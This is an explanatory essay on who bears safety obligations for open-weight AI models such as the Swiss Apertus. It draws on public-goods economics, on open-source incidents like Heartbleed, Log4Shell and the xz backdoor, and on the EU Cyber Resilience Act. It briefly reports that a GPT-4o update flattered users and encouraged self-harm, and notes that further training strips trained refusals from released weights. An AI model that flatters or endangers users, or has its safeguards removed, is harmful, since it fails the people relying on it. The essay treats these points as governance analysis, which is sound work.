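# Who Bears Safety Obligations When Open-Weight AI Models Are Public Infrastructure

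## What does it mean to treat an open-weight model as public infrastructure?

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download. Companies publish such models, as do universities and research institutes working with public money. Some publicly funded developers call their models infrastructure, and advocates of public AI compare such models to highways, libraries and the water supply.

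Calling an open-weight model public infrastructure implies that someone is responsible for its safety. An authority inspects a public bridge, repairs it, closes it when it becomes dangerous and faces claims if it collapses. There is no agreement on who should do the equivalent work for a downloadable model, and some of it may be impossible because the developer can't monitor how people use the weights or recall them after release. The question becomes more pressing as models improve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models roughly four months behind closed ones, so a capability found only in closed models today will probably be available to download within a year.

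### Weights, and what may come with them

A language model is a very long calculation. Its developer writes the form of the calculation, called the architecture, as ordinary code. During training, a computer works through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the calculation until the model predicts that text well. The resulting numbers are stored in a file. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026), the technical report on a Swiss public model, gives the size of the larger version's file as 70 billion numbers, or about 132 gigabytes. Anyone who has the file and software to run it can use the model without contacting its maker, and can also train it further, which changes the numbers. The file contains no record of where the numbers came from.

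In 2024, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source software licences, tried to settle what a developer must publish besides the weights for a model to count as open source. Its Open Source AI Definition starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This must include a list of where to get any of the data that is public or for sale.

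The developer need not publish the training data itself. According to the Open Source Initiative's FAQ *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, this data is not equivalent to source code because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from that data. FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) lists the missing data requirement among critics' main objections, along with the more basic one that the term "open source" cannot apply to AI at all. The matter is still unsettled, and the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future.

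White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, took a different route and graded releases. They separate two things that the word "open" runs together. Completeness is how much of the material behind a model its developer has published. Openness is whether the licences leave people free to use, change and pass on what they receive. The framework sorts 17 components into three classes:

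- Class III, "Open Model": the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, and short descriptions of the model and its data.
- Class II, "Open Tooling": all of that, plus the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data.
- Class I, "Open Science": all of that, plus the training datasets, the code that prepared them, intermediate versions of the weights, and a full research paper.

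Under this scheme, a release gets no class at all if its weights carry a restrictive licence. White and colleagues count BLOOM, which the BigScience collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer, as only "source-available" because its licence restricts what people may do with it.

These standards differ. A developer who described its data thoroughly but withheld the datasets could meet the OSI's definition and still miss Class I. The term "fully open model" refers to releases near the top of the scale, which include training data, code and documentation alongside the weights. Such releases are rare. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data information required by the OSI's definition.

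For safety, open weights and full openness differ in what outsiders can check. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public* that researchers who lack the training data and methods can observe a model's outputs but cannot verify its developer's safety claims or fully explain its behaviour. Full openness therefore helps researchers diagnose problems, but it does not make it possible to recall copies that have already been released.

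### Apertus

ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, lead the Apertus project with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), under the name Swiss AI Initiative. They released version 1.0 in September 2025 in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano et al., 2026) reports training on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from roughly 1,800 languages, with about 40 per cent of the data in languages other than English. The project was publicly funded. EPFL's *Apertus* lists as funders the ETH Board, which supervises the federal institutes, and CSCS, which contributed more than 10 million hours of processor time.

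Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. It accepts images and sound as well as text, and CSCS (2026) promises regular updates over the coming years. Xu and colleagues describe the project as open in its weights, data, code, training recipes and values. By values they mean a published charter of the principles that guide the model's behaviour. The weights and code are under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

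The only restriction on downloading the files from the platform Hugging Face is that a person must first log in, share an email address and username with the developers, and accept an acceptable-use policy. Such a policy fits poorly with the OSI's freedom to use a system for any purpose. The email addresses give the developers one of their few ways to reach some of the people who hold copies.

Ibrahim (2026), in the Swissinfo article *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus has been downloaded four million times from Hugging Face. Downloads do not measure use, however, and the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knew of only about 70 outside deployments and just over a hundred derivative models, which others made by changing Apertus's weights. The canton of Ticino has decided to move its automated translation of administrative documents to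 Apertus, and its migration office benefits most. The Basel news outlet Bajour runs a local copy to prepare political news, and AI Singapore has adapted the model for Southeast Asian languages. The Zurich agency Liip tested it in a search tool for citizens' questions, but found it worse than commercial models at limiting its answers to the available sources and has not used it for a client.

### Public good and infrastructure

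Economists call something a public good if one person's use does not leave less of it for others and there is no practical way to keep people from using it. Street lighting is an example.

Published weights are both non-rival and non-excludable. Using a copy of Apertus in Singapore takes nothing away from a copy in Ticino. A developer can exclude everybody by not publishing, but after publication anyone with a copy can pass it on, and Apache 2.0 permits this. The gate at Hugging Face therefore stops only people who cannot find the file elsewhere. A restrictive licence, such as the one Meta attaches to its Llama models, can make some uses unlawful, but it restrains only people who respect it or whom the owner can find and sue.

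The computing power needed to run the weights passes neither test. A processor that is busy with one person's question is not free for another's, and its owner can turn away anyone who does not pay. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, took at least eight specialised chips, even with the weights compressed. At about $25,000 each, those chips cost about $200,000, not including the servers. Running the model at full precision with the longest inputs took twelve chips. Smaller models need much less hardware. The firm OnPrem.ai found a way to fit the 70-billion-weight version of Apertus onto a single processor with 96 gigabytes of memory.

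Because of costs like these, Tan and colleagues call models "impure public goods". They compare them to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so vast that readers must hire a guide to find anything. For questions of responsibility, it seems more useful to separate the weights from the computing needed to run them. Nobody can shut people out of published weights, but the owner of a data centre can refuse them the use of its machines. That owner therefore has a kind of control that the developer has given up, even though it may have neither trained nor changed the model. Apertus has several such hosts. CSCS runs a service for Swiss academics, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announces another on what it calls an "inference utility" (inference is the running of a trained model).

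Infrastructure, as distinct from a public good, is a shared input on which many later uses depend. A toll motorway is infrastructure even though only paying drivers can use it, while a poem out of copyright is a public good on which hardly anything depends. Tan and colleagues want governments to treat AI as they treat highways and electricity. Xu and colleagues write that language models "are becoming infrastructure". "Becoming" is about right for their own, since seventy known deployments are a start, but most of the organisations involved could probably switch to another open model with some trouble.

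The derivative models are better evidence of dependence. Researchers at EPFL used Apertus as one of the bases for MeditronFO, a framework for building medical models, and a fault in Apertus may well carry over to the models they build on it. Inherited faults can be hard to trace. Apertus 1.5 sometimes states, particularly in less common languages, that another company created it. Xu and colleagues found nothing in their later-stage training data that would teach this, and they suspect that text generated by other models got into the training material.

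### What a developer gives up on release

The comparison with roads and water fails when it comes to control. A water company can close a valve, and a company that runs a model on its own computers and serves customers over the internet has similar control. It can monitor requests, block users, or withdraw the model altogether. It can also patch the model, and the correction reaches every customer at once because they all use the company's copy.

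*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loss with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier one. Later that year it released gpt-oss-120b as open weights. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have taken down the page and published a corrected file, but every existing copy would have kept working as before. At the time of the paper, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, nearly as many downloads as Apertus reached in a year.

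Safeguards do not survive release well either. Developers often filter the text going into and out of a hosted model, but anyone who runs the model privately can leave those filters off. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but further training removes them too. Before Apertus was released, Xu and colleagues made versions of the model without the refusals and tested those, because they expected somebody else to remove the refusals later.

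After release, the developers of Apertus rely mostly on persuasion. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the download page for the smaller model, strongly advises people to download new weights every six months, partly for data protection. If someone asks for the removal of personal information, the developers try to filter it out of the data for later releases. This doesn't change copies already downloaded, so a canton benefits only if it updates its copy. The developers also depend on users' goodwill to learn how people use the model. ICTjournal's *L'IA suisse Apertus s'associe à Lumo, l'assistant IA de Proton* (2026) reports an agreement that gives them access to feedback volunteered by users of Lumo, Proton's AI assistant.

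Some of the lost control passes to whoever runs a copy. A hosting company can monitor requests, limit them and block users, as Solaiman and colleagues note, but only on its own service. On a private machine only the owner has that power, which appeals to many users. A migration office that handles personal papers has good reason to want a model that no outside supplier can monitor or change overnight. Xu and colleagues recommend Apertus to public administrations for this reason, as a model "whose behavior is fixed and documented". The drawback is that no outsider can patch such a model in an emergency.

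### The actors and the five kinds of obligation

Half a dozen organisations may come between a model's funder and the person who reads its output, each with different control over the weights.

| Actor | Part played | In the case of Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Pays for the model | The ETH Board; CSCS, in computing time |
| Developer | Trains and first publishes the model (EU AI law uses the word "provider") | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS |
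| Steward | A legal person that gives an open project sustained support without selling it, a role that EU cybersecurity law defines for software | The developers do this work themselves |
| Host platform | Stores weights for download, or runs models for others | Hugging Face; Public AI |
| Modifier | Trains a released model further or otherwise changes it | AI Singapore |
| Deployer | Puts a model to use in a product or service | The canton of Ticino; Bajour |
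| User | Works with that product or service | An official reading a translated file |
| State | Makes and enforces the rules | Swiss authorities, and foreign ones where people use the model abroad |

One body can appear in several rows. CSCS contributed computing time, helped build the model and now hosts it, and Swiss public authorities act as funder, deployer and lawmaker. Someone the model harms may not appear in any row. For example, an applicant whose papers it mistranslates has never used the model and may not know it exists.

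These actors might have five safety obligations: to prevent harm, to find and report flaws, to repair them, to respond to misuse, and to compensate people for harm. A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of its safety or security policy, whether or not harm has followed. Each obligation may come from law, a contract or a voluntary commitment. The stated aim of releasing new Apertus weights at least twice a year looks like a voluntary commitment.

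Several of these duties came up before the release of version 1.5. A month before it came out, 15 organisations tested the weights. One of them, an outside firm called OnPrem.ai, found a fault in the 70-billion-parameter version. After sending a request to another program, the model kept writing and made up the program's reply. The cause was a wrong setting, and OnPrem.ai then confirmed that the release candidate was fixed. The repair was quick because few copies existed and the developers knew who had them.

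Suppose the same fault had come to light a month after release. The developers could have corrected their own file within days, but each host, modifier and deployer would have had to learn of the correction and apply it to a separate copy. Misuse is harder to fix, since someone misusing a model is unlikely to install an update that prevents it. Compensation does not require access to the weights, but it does require someone with the money to pay. White and colleagues observe that open-source licences protect the developer from liability, so an applicant harmed by a mistranslation would be more likely to seek compensation from the canton that relied on it.

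## Why does safety work on a shared resource go unpaid?

When OnPrem.ai found the fault in Apertus 1.5 before its release, everyone who later downloaded the model benefited, including people who had never heard of OnPrem.ai. The weights are a public good, and so is much of the work that makes them safer. Since the 1950s, economists have had an explanation for why too little of this kind of work gets done, and several cases from open-source software can be used to test it.

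### What a group would pay for, and what its members pay

A person buying bread stops when another loaf is worth less to them than its price. An extra hour spent testing a shared model is different because it serves every user at once. Its value to the group is the sum of its values to all of them, and the group should keep paying for more hours until that sum falls to the cost of an hour. This is the Samuelson condition, named after the economist Paul Samuelson, who formalised it in 1954. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, gives the usual version, which assumes that taxes do not distort people's choices. For n people it is

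MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MC

where MRS, the marginal rate of substitution, is the amount of private goods (or money) that a person would give up for one more unit of the public good, and MC is the cost of that unit.

Nobody knows how much each person values a public good. Someone would have to ask, and a person who expects to pay according to their answer does better by understating it. As Samuelson wrote, "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind*, 2017). Voluntary contributions fail for this reason, as do markets. Hammond writes in *The Economist as Social Physician* that Samuelson offered no workable alternative.

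A shared good can go unfunded even when only two people are involved. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays for it alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100. Bob does better by keeping his money whatever Sally does, and the same is true for Sally, so neither pays and the station isn't built.

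*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) gives three reasons why larger groups are worse at providing shared benefits. Each member gets a smaller share of the benefit and so has less reason to contribute. Any one member, or any handful, is less likely to gain enough to justify providing the benefit for everyone. Larger groups are also harder to organise. In a very large group, nobody notices whether a particular member has contributed. Olson expected such groups to provide themselves with nothing unless someone forces members to contribute or offers them a "selective incentive", a reward that only contributors receive.

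The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that this argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The name is a little unfair to Olson, who thought that small groups, and groups in which one member has a lot at stake, often provide some of the shared good.

### Sum, greatest effort, least effort

How far a group falls short also depends on how its members' efforts combine. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) took three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer had analysed in 1983 and applied them to computer security. Safety can depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the least single effort or on the greatest. Varian illustrates these cases with a walled city. The wall's strength may depend on the total work of its builders. If attackers can climb over the lowest stretch, only that stretch counts. If there are several walls, only the highest one may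 matter.

Let xᵢ be the effort of user i, cᵢ the cost of each unit of it, and vᵢ the value that this user puts on the system working. F is the combined effort, and P(F) is the probability that the system works, which rises with F but by less and less. On average, user i gets

P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ

A user keeps working on safety as long as the extra safety is worth more to that user than it costs. Where users' efforts add up to a total F, user i stops when vᵢ·P′(F) = cᵢ, where P′(F) is the gain in probability from one more unit of effort. Each user therefore has a target for total effort, which is higher for users with more at stake per unit of cost. The user with the highest target works until the total reaches it. That total exceeds everyone else's target, so the others do nothing.

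When safety depends only on the greatest effort by any one user, smaller efforts are wasted, so again one user works while the rest wait. Varian expects the worker to be the user with the most at stake relative to cost. But if the users are much alike, the mathematics doesn't determine which one will work, and each may wait for somebody else to start.

When safety depends on whichever user does the least, no user gains by working harder than that one. Each user matches the others' effort up to a personal target, so effort settles no higher than the lowest target in the group. It could settle lower, because a user who expects the others to do nothing gains nothing by working alone. Varian treats the best of these outcomes as the likely one because every user prefers it.

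The gap between what users do alone and what is best for the group can be large even when the work is cheap. Suppose 1,000 users share a system whose chance of being safe is 1 − e^(−x), where x is their total effort. Each unit of effort costs 1, and each user values safety at 2. A user acting alone stops when 2e^(−x) = 1, which gives x = ln 2, or about 0.69 units, and a 50 per cent chance of safety. Because every user has the same target, nobody adds more once the total reaches 0.69. For the group, another unit is worth 2,000e^(−x). Samuelson's condition sets this equal to the cost of 1, which gives x = ln 2,000, or about 7.6 units, and a 99.95 per cent chance of safety. The missing work would cost about 7 and bring benefits worth 999.

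More users widen the gap. With a million users, each would still stop at 0.69 units, while the best total for the group would rise to 14.5. Olson discussed a similar case in a footnote, where a good is so cheap that one member of a huge group will provide a little of it for everybody, and called it "surely empirically trivial". Such cases are fairly common in software, because a programmer who has fixed a bug for private reasons can share the fix with almost no effort.

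The gap narrows when some users have more at stake than others. If one of the 1,000 users is a company that values safety at 200, it will do x = ln 200, or 5.3, units of work and raise the chance of safety to 99.5 per cent, while the other 999 do nothing. Olson described this as the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Relying on such a user may be the most realistic hope for shared safety work, though the company will look for the faults that matter to it.

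The least-effort case fails because a single user who places a lower value on safety can reduce it for everyone. All 1,000 users have to do the work, so raising the level by one unit costs the group 1,000. The best level for the group is where 2,000e^(−x) = 1,000, which is ln 2, the same level the users choose for themselves. Nobody can free-ride because nobody's effort replaces anyone else's. But if one user values safety at 1.1 instead of 2, that user stops at ln 1.1, about 0.095 units, and the chance of safety drops from 50 per cent to 9 per cent for everyone. If that user values safety at 1 or less, the chance drops to zero.

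Varian proposes a different remedy for each case. Where efforts add up, making the party who can do the work most cheaply liable for everyone else's losses is enough. In the example, a user who would owe the others 1,998 after a failure would choose to do the full 7.6 units. Where safety depends on the least effort, that rule is not enough, so Varian proposes a standard of due care, under which only those who fall below the standard pay for the others' losses. Both remedies require someone the injured can hold liable, which open-source licences are written to prevent.

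### Where model safety tasks fall

Testing is closest to the case where the benefit depends on the sum of everyone's contributions, because people who try a model in different languages and for different purposes test cases that others miss. But *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that assigning extra people to the same check can make a system less reliable, since each relies on the others. Giving each tester responsibility for a separate area would probably help.

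When reliability depends on everyone's combined effort, Varian finds that letting one party move first never improves it and can reduce it. Reliability falls when the party with the most at stake relative to its costs moves first, does nothing, and leaves the work to someone who will do less. A developer who publishes an untested model may be moving first and leaving the testing to others. If an organisation that uses the model has more at stake than the developer, it will do as much testing as it would have done anyway. Otherwise, the model gets less testing than the developer would have done alone.

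Cleaning training data is a greatest-effort task. Once one group has removed personal details and harmful material from a public dataset and shared the result, every later developer can train on it, and a second, sloppier cleaning adds nothing. Nobody had this job for LAION-5B, a very large public collection of images and captions. Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes disputes over its consent, provenance and harmful content in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, and notes that it began without the monitoring and sanctions needed to deal with them. Outsiders can clean only the data they can access, which is a practical argument for fully open models. Even when they can access it, cleaning the data doesn't change an existing model until somebody pays to retrain it.

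For some harms, installing corrected versions is a least-effort task, because protection is only as good as the most outdated copy in use. Personal data is the clearest example, since details that the Apertus developers filter out of a new release may still be extractable from an older one. For other faults, treating the task as purely least-effort is too pessimistic. If Ticino corrects its translation system and Bajour doesn't correct its own copy, Ticino's translations still get better. Varian accepts that many real systems mix the three cases.

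A large following can therefore make a system more or less reliable. Varian shows that when some users find the work harder than others, adding users improves reliability if it depends on their combined effort, because the group is more likely to include someone who can do the work easily. Adding users reduces reliability if it depends on whoever does the least, because the group is also more likely to include someone who finds the work burdensome.

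The formula can also leave out harm to people who are not users, such as an applicant whose papers a canton mistranslates. The value v is what safety is worth to the user who does the work, so it includes the applicant's loss only if the canton has to compensate the applicant or cares anyway. Otherwise, even the level of effort that is best for the users as a group is too low.

### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

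OpenSSL is a free library that much of the web uses to encrypt traffic. In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The flaw had been in the code for two years.

The OpenSSL Software Foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to a post by Steve Marquess, who handled the project's money, reproduced in *economics of free software* (2014). ACM Queue calculated that this would pay for roughly 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code. The now-famous donation figure is a little misleading because the foundation also sold support contracts and consulting. Vinyl Cache's *Raking in the dough on Free and Open Source Software* puts its total income in the previous year at about €700,000. Even so, IT Pro's *OpenSSL founder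 warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed* reports that it had one full-time employee, while Marquess thought it needed half a dozen. Marquess told LinuxInsider that most of the developers were part-time volunteers with day jobs.

The difference between the two sums fits Olson's argument better than the $2,000 alone does. Companies paid well for help with their own problems, a private good, and almost nothing for work that would have helped everyone. OpenSSL had never had a security audit, according to Marquess in an article republished by Portside.

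Self-interest explains why OpenSSL lacked funding better than it explains why its developers kept working on it. Marquess attributed their work to "pride in craftsmanship" and a sense of responsibility, in a passage reproduced by Zeus News, and wrote that one of them gave up considerable commercial income rather than neglect OpenSSL. Varian's formula can account for this if v includes pride, but that would mean the security of a large part of the web depended on how a few programmers felt about their work.

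OpenSSL's developers had a corrected version ready on the day of the announcement, but getting it installed was harder. Schneier on Security pointed to cheap devices with OpenSSL built in, which their owners could not upgrade and would have to throw away. Websites also had to replace so many certificates that issuers could hardly keep up.

Log4j is a free Java library that records what a program is doing. In December 2021 a flaw in it, known as Log4Shell, became public. An attacker could take over a machine by getting Log4j to record a certain line of text. The Apache Software Foundation hosts the project but does not pay people to write its code. One of the volunteer maintainers, Ralph Goers, had a full-time job elsewhere and three sponsors on the code-sharing site GitHub. The volunteers still published a fix and three further corrections within the month. Many organisations then had to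 find out whether they used Log4j at all, because it was built into products they had bought from others. In July 2022 the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. With more money, the maintainers might have found the flaw during the eight years it was in the code, but they still could not have installed the fix on other organisations' systems.

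Attackers can also exploit a project's reliance on unpaid work, as happened with xz, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin maintained it as a hobby, unpaid and almost alone. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send in useful improvements. Other accounts, probably belonging to the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to accept help. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 released versions containing a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the cause before the code reached the stable releases of the main Linux distributions.

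Jia Tan's contributions did not help, so a model that simply adds up everyone's effort does not fit this case. Varian has a version that does, in which safety depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the attacker has the lower cost-benefit ratio, the defender has to work as hard as possible and the attacker still matches that effort. A volunteer quickly reaches the limit of what they can do. Freund, an outsider, made a discovery that happened to be enough, and nobody had assigned him the work or paid him for it.

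### Paying for upkeep

Heartbleed prompted donations to OpenSSL, which came to about $9,000 in the first week, mostly from individuals, IT Pro reported. Then Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Cisco and Amazon agreed to give $300,000 each over three years, according to LXer. The Linux Foundation, an industry body that supports open-source projects, pooled such pledges in the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid for full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit.

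This is roughly what Olson's theory predicts for a small group of large members who can each see whether the others have paid. The theory explains less well why they waited. They had just as much at stake in 2013 but probably did not know it. ACM Queue's remark that security is "a game you can win only by losing first" fits that reading.

In 2020 the Linux Foundation brought this work into a broader body, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). After Log4Shell, OpenSSF drew up a two-year plan costing about $150 million. A handful of large companies initially pledged around $30 million, about a fifth of what their own organisation thought necessary.

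Governments can fund this work through taxes, which avoids the need for pledges. The German government set up the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, to pay for work on basic open-source software. The fund has supported Log4j, among other projects. Under its 2021 AI strategy, France invested in the core developers of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library with more than 3.5 billion downloads (Smith, Patel and colleagues, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, 2026).

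Neither pledges nor taxes solve Samuelson's problem of finding out what people value. A fund has to know which projects matter, and the companies that depend on a project may not know themselves. When the strange accounts began to pressure Collin in 2022, corporate money for critical open-source software had been available for eight years, and he was still maintaining xz as a hobby. Model developers have one advantage, since a popular model is much easier to notice than a compression tool, but the datasets and small programs behind the model are no easier to notice.

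### Can users govern it themselves?

Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, argued that shared resources don't need either a private owner or a state to look after them. She studied irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that their users had managed successfully, in some cases for centuries. These were common-pool resources, which are hard to fence off but can be used up. Lasting arrangements tended to meet eight conditions, which Garrido-Merchán uses to classify attempts at collective control over AI. The table applies these conditions to published weights and, separately, to the organised work around a model, such as testing, repair and hosting.

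| Ostrom's condition | Published weights | The work around them |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | No; anyone with a copy can pass it on | Yes, if the project has members |
| Rules that fit local conditions and tie use to contribution | No; users owe nothing | Possible for computing time and support |
| A say in the rules for those affected | Little left to decide after release | Possible for the next version |
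| Monitoring by people answerable to users | No; private use is out of sight | Possible on a hosted service |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | No; nobody can withdraw a copy | A host can warn, limit and then block |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Only between parties who can find each other | Possible |
| Freedom from official interference in organising | Usually | Usually, through a foundation or cooperative |
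| Smaller groups nested in larger ones | Adds no control over copies | Possible, for instance by language |

The conditions mostly fail for the weights. Garrido-Merchán argues that weights can still be a commons because maintaining them uses up scarce resources, even though copying them does not. Hosting the weights, documenting them and defending their licences all take somebody's time. That seems right, and it fits the xz case well, where users exhausted the maintainer while the code remained as plentiful as ever. But on this account the commons is the people who look after the model rather than the model itself. Any rules they agree on among themselves still do not bind a stranger with a copy.

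Garrido-Merchán concedes much of this, rating graduated penalties as the least developed of the eight conditions across AI projects. Projects can do little about free-riders besides excluding them socially. The ratings are Garrido-Merchán's own judgement, offered as "a map, not a measurement". Licences are supposed to help by requiring users to contribute in return, and Garrido-Merchán counts BLOOM's licence as one that does this. It is a poor example because a company can obey every restriction in it without contributing any maintenance.

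Ostrom's conditions are more likely to be met where someone can still withhold a benefit from those who don't contribute. A host can reserve computing time for organisations that help with testing. A project can give contributors support, or let them try a new version early, as the Apertus developers did with 15 organisations. These are Olson's selective incentives, and OpenSSL's support contracts worked in much the same way. Giving safety corrections only to those who pay would be the strongest incentive, but it would leave known faults in everyone else's copies. That would put at risk people such as the migration applicant, who never chose the model and cannot join the group that maintains it.

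## What do open-source foundations owe their users, and would the same duties suit models?

Non-profit foundations such as the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j, look after open-source projects without selling them, and have traditionally promised users very little. A 2024 European law now gives them some duties as "open-source software stewards", a role that is probably the closest thing in law to a caretaker for a public model. These duties suit a model's code and the servers behind it fairly well but suit its weights badly, and it is unclear whether they apply to weights at all.

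### What foundations do, and what they disclaim

The Apache, Linux, Eclipse and Python foundations give projects a legal entity, which a scattered group of programmers lacks. A foundation can own a project's name, sign contracts, take donations and respond to legal demands. The Python Software Foundation, for example, holds the Python trademarks and runs the index that programmers download Python packages from. The Linux Foundation supports more than 1,000 projects, according to It's FOSS's *PyTorch Foundation Expands Its Open Source AI Portfolio With Helion and Safetensors*.

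Some foundations do much more than others. A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* describes three levels of support. Some bodies only manage a project's brand, set its governance rules, organise events or collect donations. Others also supply the systems programmers work on, such as the servers that store the code and the keys that sign each release. The most involved employ developers, review code, manage releases and handle reports of vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit).

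Apache leaves technical decisions to a committee of volunteers in each project but sets rules for releases. A release needs at least three votes in favour from committee members and more votes for than against, and voting normally stays open for 72 hours. Apache's central security team receives reports and advises the committees, but each project's volunteers write the fixes.

On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, of Alibaba Cloud's security team, privately reported the Log4Shell flaw in Log4j to Apache. Under Apache's procedure, its own security team passes a report to the project's committee, which acknowledges and investigates it. If the flaw is real, the committee gets an identifying number for it, prepares a fix, votes on the release, and only then announces the flaw. Apache asks the reporter to keep quiet until that point. But instructions for the Log4Shell attack were public by 9 December,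 and the committee released its first fix the next day, sixteen days after the report. Apache could then only publish an announcement, because it has no list of the people who run Log4j.

No contract obliged Apache to do even this much. The Apache 2.0 licence supplies software "as is", with no warranty that it works or suits any purpose, and leaves the risk with the user. Contributors are liable for damage only if they accepted liability in writing or the law imposes it, as it may for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Anyone who redistributes the software may sell a warranty of their own. Apertus uses the same licence, so the canton of Ticino took the weights on these terms.

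Mike Bursell, who co-chairs a policy working group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), goes further than the licence and writes that maintainers have no obligation, "legal or moral", to help the manufacturers that use their code. The moral claim is debatable, and OpenSSL's developers evidently felt they owed their users something. But manufacturers and regulators cannot rely on volunteers feeling such a duty. By Bursell's account, European lawmakers came to accept this and looked for organisations willing to take on some of the work.

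### The steward in the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market, and most of its duties fall on manufacturers. The Act largely excludes open-source software that its publisher doesn't make money from, even though many commercial products depend on it. The Act's role of "open-source software steward" fills part of this gap.

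Article 3(14) of the Cyber Resilience Act defines a steward as a legal person, other than the manufacturer, that aims to give systematic, sustained support to the development of specific free and open-source software products intended for commercial activities, and that ensures their viability. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* considers this broad enough to cover the Apache, Linux and Eclipse foundations. The definition excludes individuals, so Lasse Collin would have had no obligations under the Act for maintaining xz. Most open-source projects have no steward, according to an industry working group cited in heise's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

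Article 24, which Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) reproduces, contains the steward's duties:

- A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities. The policy must deal with recording and correcting vulnerabilities, encourage developers to report them voluntarily, and promote the sharing of information about them.
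- It must cooperate with market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, when they ask. If they give reasons, it must also hand over the documents behind its policy.
- If it takes part in developing the software, it must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting.
- If it provides the systems on which developers work, it must report severe security incidents affecting those systems and inform users.

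The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. OpenSSF's playbook for stewards gives the timetable for an exploited vulnerability: an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. The European Commission's March draft ties these duties to the three levels of support. A steward that only manages the brand and donations has no duty to report. One that supplies servers must report severe incidents, and one that supplies both servers and programmers must also report exploited vulnerabilities.

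Article 64(10) of the Act exempts stewards from administrative fines for any breach of the Act, as the European Commission confirms on its page about open source. According to the Act's preamble, member states should not impose other financial penalties instead. An authority can still order a steward to correct a breach.

Most of the Act, including Article 24, applies from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026. The earlier date may not bind stewards, who have this duty only through Article 24. OpenSSF's *The CRA Stewards One Pager* calls the September date a deadline for manufacturers, which suggests stewards have until December 2027.

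The table compares what the Act requires of stewards and manufacturers under each of the five safety obligations.

| Obligation | Steward | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | Encourages secure development through a policy | Assesses the risks, designs the product to meet the Act's security requirements and checks the components it builds in |
| Find and report flaws | Reports exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, depending on its level of support | Reports both, and tests the product regularly |
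| Repair flaws | Encourages the developers to do it | Deals with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter |
| Respond to misuse | No specific duty | Only where the misuse creates a cybersecurity risk |
| Compensate | No duty under this Act | No duty under this Act, though product liability law may require it |

### Who answers for a project

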